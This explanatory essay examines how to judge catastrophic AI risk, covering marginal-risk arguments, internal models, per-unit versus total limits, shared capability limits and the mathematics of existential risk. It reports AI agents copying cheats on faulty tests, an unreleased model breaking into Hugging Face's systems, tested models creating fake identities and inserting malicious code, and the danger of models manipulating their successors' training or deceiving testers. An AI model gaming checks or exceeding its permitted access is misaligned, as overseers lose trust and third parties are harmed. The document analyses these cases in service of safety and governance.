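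Cheating spread less when the honest agents in the networks posted warnings, reaching 12% instead of 30%. On a second problem, none of the agents in the networks cheated. The results also depended on the model. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to agents doing other work.

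Similar behaviour has appeared outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs on a platform that automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents looking there for good technique found fraudulent proofs. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes a more cautious claim about how strongly such behaviour spreads, because in one incident the agents probably found the message board that encouraged cheating only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by controlling what each agent sees, and they give good reason to test agents in the groups they will work in. Vaid also suggests that a system should accept code only after it passes hidden tests, because warnings worked much less well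 once the record had marked a cheat as accepted.

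## Judging arguments about catastrophic risk

Unlike Waymo's crashes, an AI catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control, might happen only once, so nobody could measure its rate beforehand. It might also be unrelated to the number of uses. A model could cause it during testing, before anyone outside the company has used it, or many systems that each seem safe enough could cause it together.

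### "Almost every use is harmless"

Chatbots could be unsafe even though almost every use of them is harmless. At its mid-2025 volume, ChatGPT would handle about 900 billion messages a year. If each message had a 1 in 100 trillion chance of setting off a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.9% a year. Nobody could detect this risk from ChatGPT's record, because a year without a catastrophe would be consistent with a rate 300 times higher.

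Risk per message is also a poor measure of this kind of harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon would need many answers over weeks or months, so the danger depends on how many people try and how much the model improves their chances. Suppose 100 people try each year, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The yearly chance of an attack rises from 0.1% to 1%. If everyone else then sent twice as many harmless messages, the risk per message would halve, but the yearly chance of an attack would still be 1%.

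### Models the public never uses

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. People at both companies have debated whether to reserve future frontier models, the most capable ones, for internal use. Some think the companies should stop training new models entirely.

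An unreleased model has no public uses, so a total based on public uses would be zero. But in 2026 one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated its abilities. The company now requires monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and this monitoring takes about 20% more computing.

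The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Nobody can calculate a rate from this total without the number of test runs. Even a low rate could pose a serious risk if a single action could do great damage.

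Internal use can also be heavy. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Anthropic in August described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release but that its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Code and data made this way can affect later models, including those the public uses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the related danger that an AI system used widely inside an AI company might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

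The table compares the main ways in which a dangerous model could cause harm.

| Source of harm | Effect of keeping the model internal |
|---|---|
| A member of the public misuses it | Removes most of the risk |
| Someone steals it | Risk remains, because the company still stores the model |
| It escapes or attacks other systems during testing | Risk remains |
| It sabotages safety research or its successors | Risk remains and may grow with internal use |
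| An employee misuses it | Risk remains, and outsiders are less likely to notice |

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". To judge whether such a model is safe, an outsider would need to know how many copies are running, which systems they can reach and how much of their activity the company monitors.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies cover some internal models. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company releases it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced the first such model, Astra, in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra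 can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements, covers internal models only in some cases.

### "This release adds little to what exists"

Developers often defend a release by saying that people could already do the same harm without it. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk that one system adds to what already exists without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess it for open models, which anyone can download and which the developer can't take back. Their method has six steps:

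1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers tried the method on two harms and got opposite answers. They found that using open models to find software flaws posed a low marginal risk. Attackers already had automated tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used open models this way. Defenders could also use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

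They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, but open models require no skill, and many run on an ordinary phone or laptop. Closing down the software is no longer feasible, so the best remaining defences are to act against models made specifically for this purpose and to stop the images from spreading.

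The method is useful because it makes people specify the comparison. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little risk, but one that corrects an attacker's failed experiments might add a lot. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left part of the analysis incomplete. Those studies hadn't shown on their own that open models increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

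Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for risks that nobody has thought of. They also excluded scenarios in which AI takes over. Their finding on software flaws applies to the open models of early 2024, so a model like Astra would need a new assessment.

### How small additions raise the total

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and a regulator allows any release that raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. The first release raises it to 0.11%. The regulator then judges the second release against 0.11%, so that release can raise the risk to 0.121%. After 20 such releases, the chance is about 0.67%, nearly seven times the original level, even though every release passed the test.

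Comparing every release with the AI available at the same fixed date avoids this problem. Anthropic does so in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold depends on whether a model could replace rare experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, and Anthropic suggests judging this against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Even with a fixed date, each developer's marginal risk can be zero while the total is large. Suppose two companies have models that would be equally helpful to an attacker, who needs only one. If either model is available, the chance of a catastrophe is 1%. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk, but withdrawing both would remove the entire 1%. Parfit's example of the miners has the same structure, since no single rescuer is necessary when someone else is ready to step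 in.

This defence works only for harms where one model can take another's place. An attacker who can't use one company's model may turn to a rival's, but a rival's careless release doesn't make a company's own model any less likely to escape. If each of five companies has an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%, and removing any one company would lower that by almost a full percentage point. So a developer might reasonably cite its rivals' models when deciding how strictly to block dangerous questions, but not when deciding how securely to contain its own model.

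### What developers promise when rivals take risks

OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules for using this kind of argument.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead |
| What the company may do | Lower its own safeguards in that area | Continue developing or deploying its models |
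| Main conditions | Overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully; OpenAI announces the change; its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's | Anthropic compares itself with competitors, explains the benefits and reports its efforts to get regulation |
| Extra approval | None specified in the rule | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if marginal risk plays a major role |

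OpenAI's last condition gives less protection than it seems to. If a rival's safeguards stop half of all attacks, OpenAI could lower its own from 99% to 51% and still be the more careful company. The requirement not to raise overall risk should prevent such a large cut, but it weakens as rivals become more careless, because attackers can then easily turn to a rival instead. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so this rule may change.

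Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to pause if it couldn't. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's main justification for changing this policy was a collective action problem, since the level of risk depends on every frontier developer. Semafor reported that one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

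The case for this change is reasonable. If careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose influence over how AI develops. Anthropic admits that this situation hasn't yet arisen. The policy also requires the company to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small, which gives governments and the public a figure they can use.

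Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but every developer can make the same argument about the others. Those risks may be unavoidable for one company, but a government that can regulate all the companies could avoid them. A government should therefore look at the total risk, even though a company acting alone has reason to look at marginal risk.

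The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations involving its most capable models: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but doesn't promise to.

### One reactor and 440 reactors

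Nuclear power shows how a strict limit on each unit can still allow frequent accidents. International safety advisers have set a target for existing reactors of no more than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. For a single reactor that runs for 40 years, this means a chance of about 0.4%. The world has about 440 reactors, so at exactly that rate:

440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 events a year, or about one every 23 years

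If the number of reactors doubled and the target stayed the same, there would be one every 11 years. To keep the total constant, the regulator would have to halve the rate allowed for each reactor:

limit per unit = limit on the total ÷ number of units

Core damage doesn't always cause a public disaster. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. Reactors can fail together, as three did at Fukushima in 2011 after one tsunami, so an average of one event in 23 years doesn't mean events will be evenly spaced.

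The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose governments decided that all frontier AI together should cause no more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year. With five developers running four models each, the limit per model would be 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. A limit per model would let a developer double its total risk by running eight models instead of four. A limit per developer would prevent that, but the industry's total risk would still rise whenever a new company entered. Neither limit would cover harm from interactions between different companies' systems.

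Nobody can yet enforce a risk limit of 1 in 20,000 on an AI model. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of core damage from decades of records on how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail. AI developers have no comparable data for a model that might deceive its testers.

AI companies set thresholds for what each model can do. One of Anthropic's is whether a model could significantly help people with basic science training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Crossing such a threshold triggers safeguards for that model, but the threshold doesn't measure how many models may come close to it. Anthropic's Risk Reports are nearer to a total because they cover all its public models and some internal ones, and give an overall assessment. To get a total, a regulator would still have to combine such assessments across companies.

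### Proposals for shared limits

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a request for the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by not cooperating but both would do better if they cooperated. A company that slows down alone may lose customers without reducing the risk much, while a joint slowdown could reduce it a great deal.

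OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans, in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to share these limits, which could loosen as safety methods improve. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show it had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

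The company suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and agree on safety standards. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores.

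A shared measure would make it harder for each developer to choose the test that suits it. But perplexity depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so developers would have to agree on both. Perplexity also describes the first stage of training better than the later stages. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to hack a computer if one had received far more reinforcement learning or had better tools.

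The larger problem is that the limit, though shared by every company, applies to the capability of each model separately. Ten companies could each build a model just below the threshold, run millions of copies and still comply. Constantin points out that the proposal also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

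Another idea is an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that restricts the size of training runs and checks compliance by tracking AI chips. Computing power is easier to verify than the risk of catastrophe, and tracking chips could also support a limit on total computing. But more efficient methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

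### "The stakes are so vast that any reduction is worth the price"

Such limits would be costly, since slower development could delay medical treatments and other benefits. Some people answer that almost any cost is worth paying, because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a famous version of this calculation in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, there would be room for 10 million billion lives of about a century each. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives:

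10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad finds three errors in calculations of this kind. The title echoes Parfit's chapter.

The first mistake is to confuse cumulative risk with the risk in one period. Cumulative risk is the probability that a harm happens at least once over a long time, in this case a billion years. Humanity gets all 10 million billion lives only if it survives 10 million centuries in a row. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of that requires the risk to average less than about 2 in a million per century. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, which is about 90,000 times higher. Reducing cumulative risk by even a millionth of a percentage point could therefore require making almost every future century extraordinarily safe.

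The second error is to ignore background risk, the other dangers people face now and later. If humanity survives one threat, it may die out from another soon afterwards. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is then 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4. Removing all of this century's risk raises the sum to 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5, a gain of one century.

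The result is the same for any constant risk. At 1% per century, removing this century's risk raises the expected number of centuries survived from 99 to 100. The table shows how much the result changes if the risk later falls.

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected centuries | If someone removes this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% forever | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 20% now, 1% afterwards | 80 | 100 | 20 |
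| 20% now, 0.01% afterwards | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.01% | 1,077 | 1,346 | 269 |
| 20% for fifty centuries, then 0.01% | 4.14 | 5.18 | 1.04 |

If the future is very dangerous and stays that way, surviving this century gains little beyond the century itself. Yet people who think the future is very dangerous usually argue most strongly for reducing today's risk.

The third error Thorstad identifies is that many calculations assume the population will stay close to the largest the world can support, but birth rates have fallen below replacement in much of the world. If each century has 10% fewer people than the one before, the gain in the table's second row falls from 20 centuries to less than two, measured in centuries at today's population. Correcting the error could instead increase the gain if digital minds count as people, because computers might be able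 to run vast numbers of them.

### Whether the danger will pass

The main reply to Thorstad is that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", an idea that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, people have gained dangerous technology before learning to control it, but the risk will fall once they have better institutions or have spread to other planets. If so, the third row of the table would be closest to the truth, and removing this century's risk would gain 2,000 centuries.

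Thorstad answers, mainly in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), that the danger would have to end soon and the later risk be extremely low. The table supports him. A dangerous period of fifty centuries is nearly as bad as a permanent one, and cutting the later risk to 1% gives only a hundredth of the gain from cutting it to 0.01%. He is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall that far. Settlements on other planets, for example, would protect people better against an asteroid than against a hostile AI that could follow them.

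Some people expect AI itself to end the dangerous period, because a well-controlled superintelligence could prevent wars, pandemics and the creation of dangerous rivals. This is possible, but it assumes that people can learn to control a superintelligence and keep control of it for thousands of years.

Thorstad is right that anyone who relies on the time of perils hypothesis should argue for it. However, even a modest chance that it is true greatly raises the expected gain. Someone who gives a 10% probability to the third row and 90% to the first would expect a gain of about 200 centuries. To bring that down to two centuries, they would have to lower the 10% to about 0.05%. Since nobody has good evidence about risk in the distant future, such a low probability is as hard to defend as a high one.

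There is a strong case for reducing the risk of extinction even if we count only people alive today. Lowering that risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save an expected 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive. At $1 million per life, that would be worth $8 trillion. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make an argument of this kind in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), using ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

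Eight trillion dollars is a very high price, but it isn't "any price", and the figure assumes that the policy lowers the risk by a tenth of a point. High stakes are not evidence that a policy works. A badly designed pause could even increase the risk by giving the lead to less careful developers. A government with several ways to reduce the risk should compare how much each would reduce it for the same cost, since the stakes are the same for all.

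### Competition for attention

Attention to catastrophic risk might reduce attention to water, electricity and emissions, or the reverse. In the United States, the two concerns have grown together. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that a surge in safety fears had coincided with a backlash over data centres' strain on local resources, electricity bills and possible job losses. This is only weak evidence that the concerns don't compete for attention, because each might have grown faster without the other.

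Experiments give better evidence about whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. The study didn't focus on data centres' use of water and electricity, and it measured opinions rather than what politicians do.

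Competition is more likely among politicians, whose time is limited. Comparing the hearings, bills and enforcement budgets devoted to each issue would show whether one gets less as the other gets more. Some measures could help with both. A public register of large data centres, listing their power demand and chips, would help grid planners and anyone enforcing a limit on training. A local ban on large data centres can protect a town's water supply, but it doesn't reduce the catastrophic risk if the developer builds the same data centre in another state.
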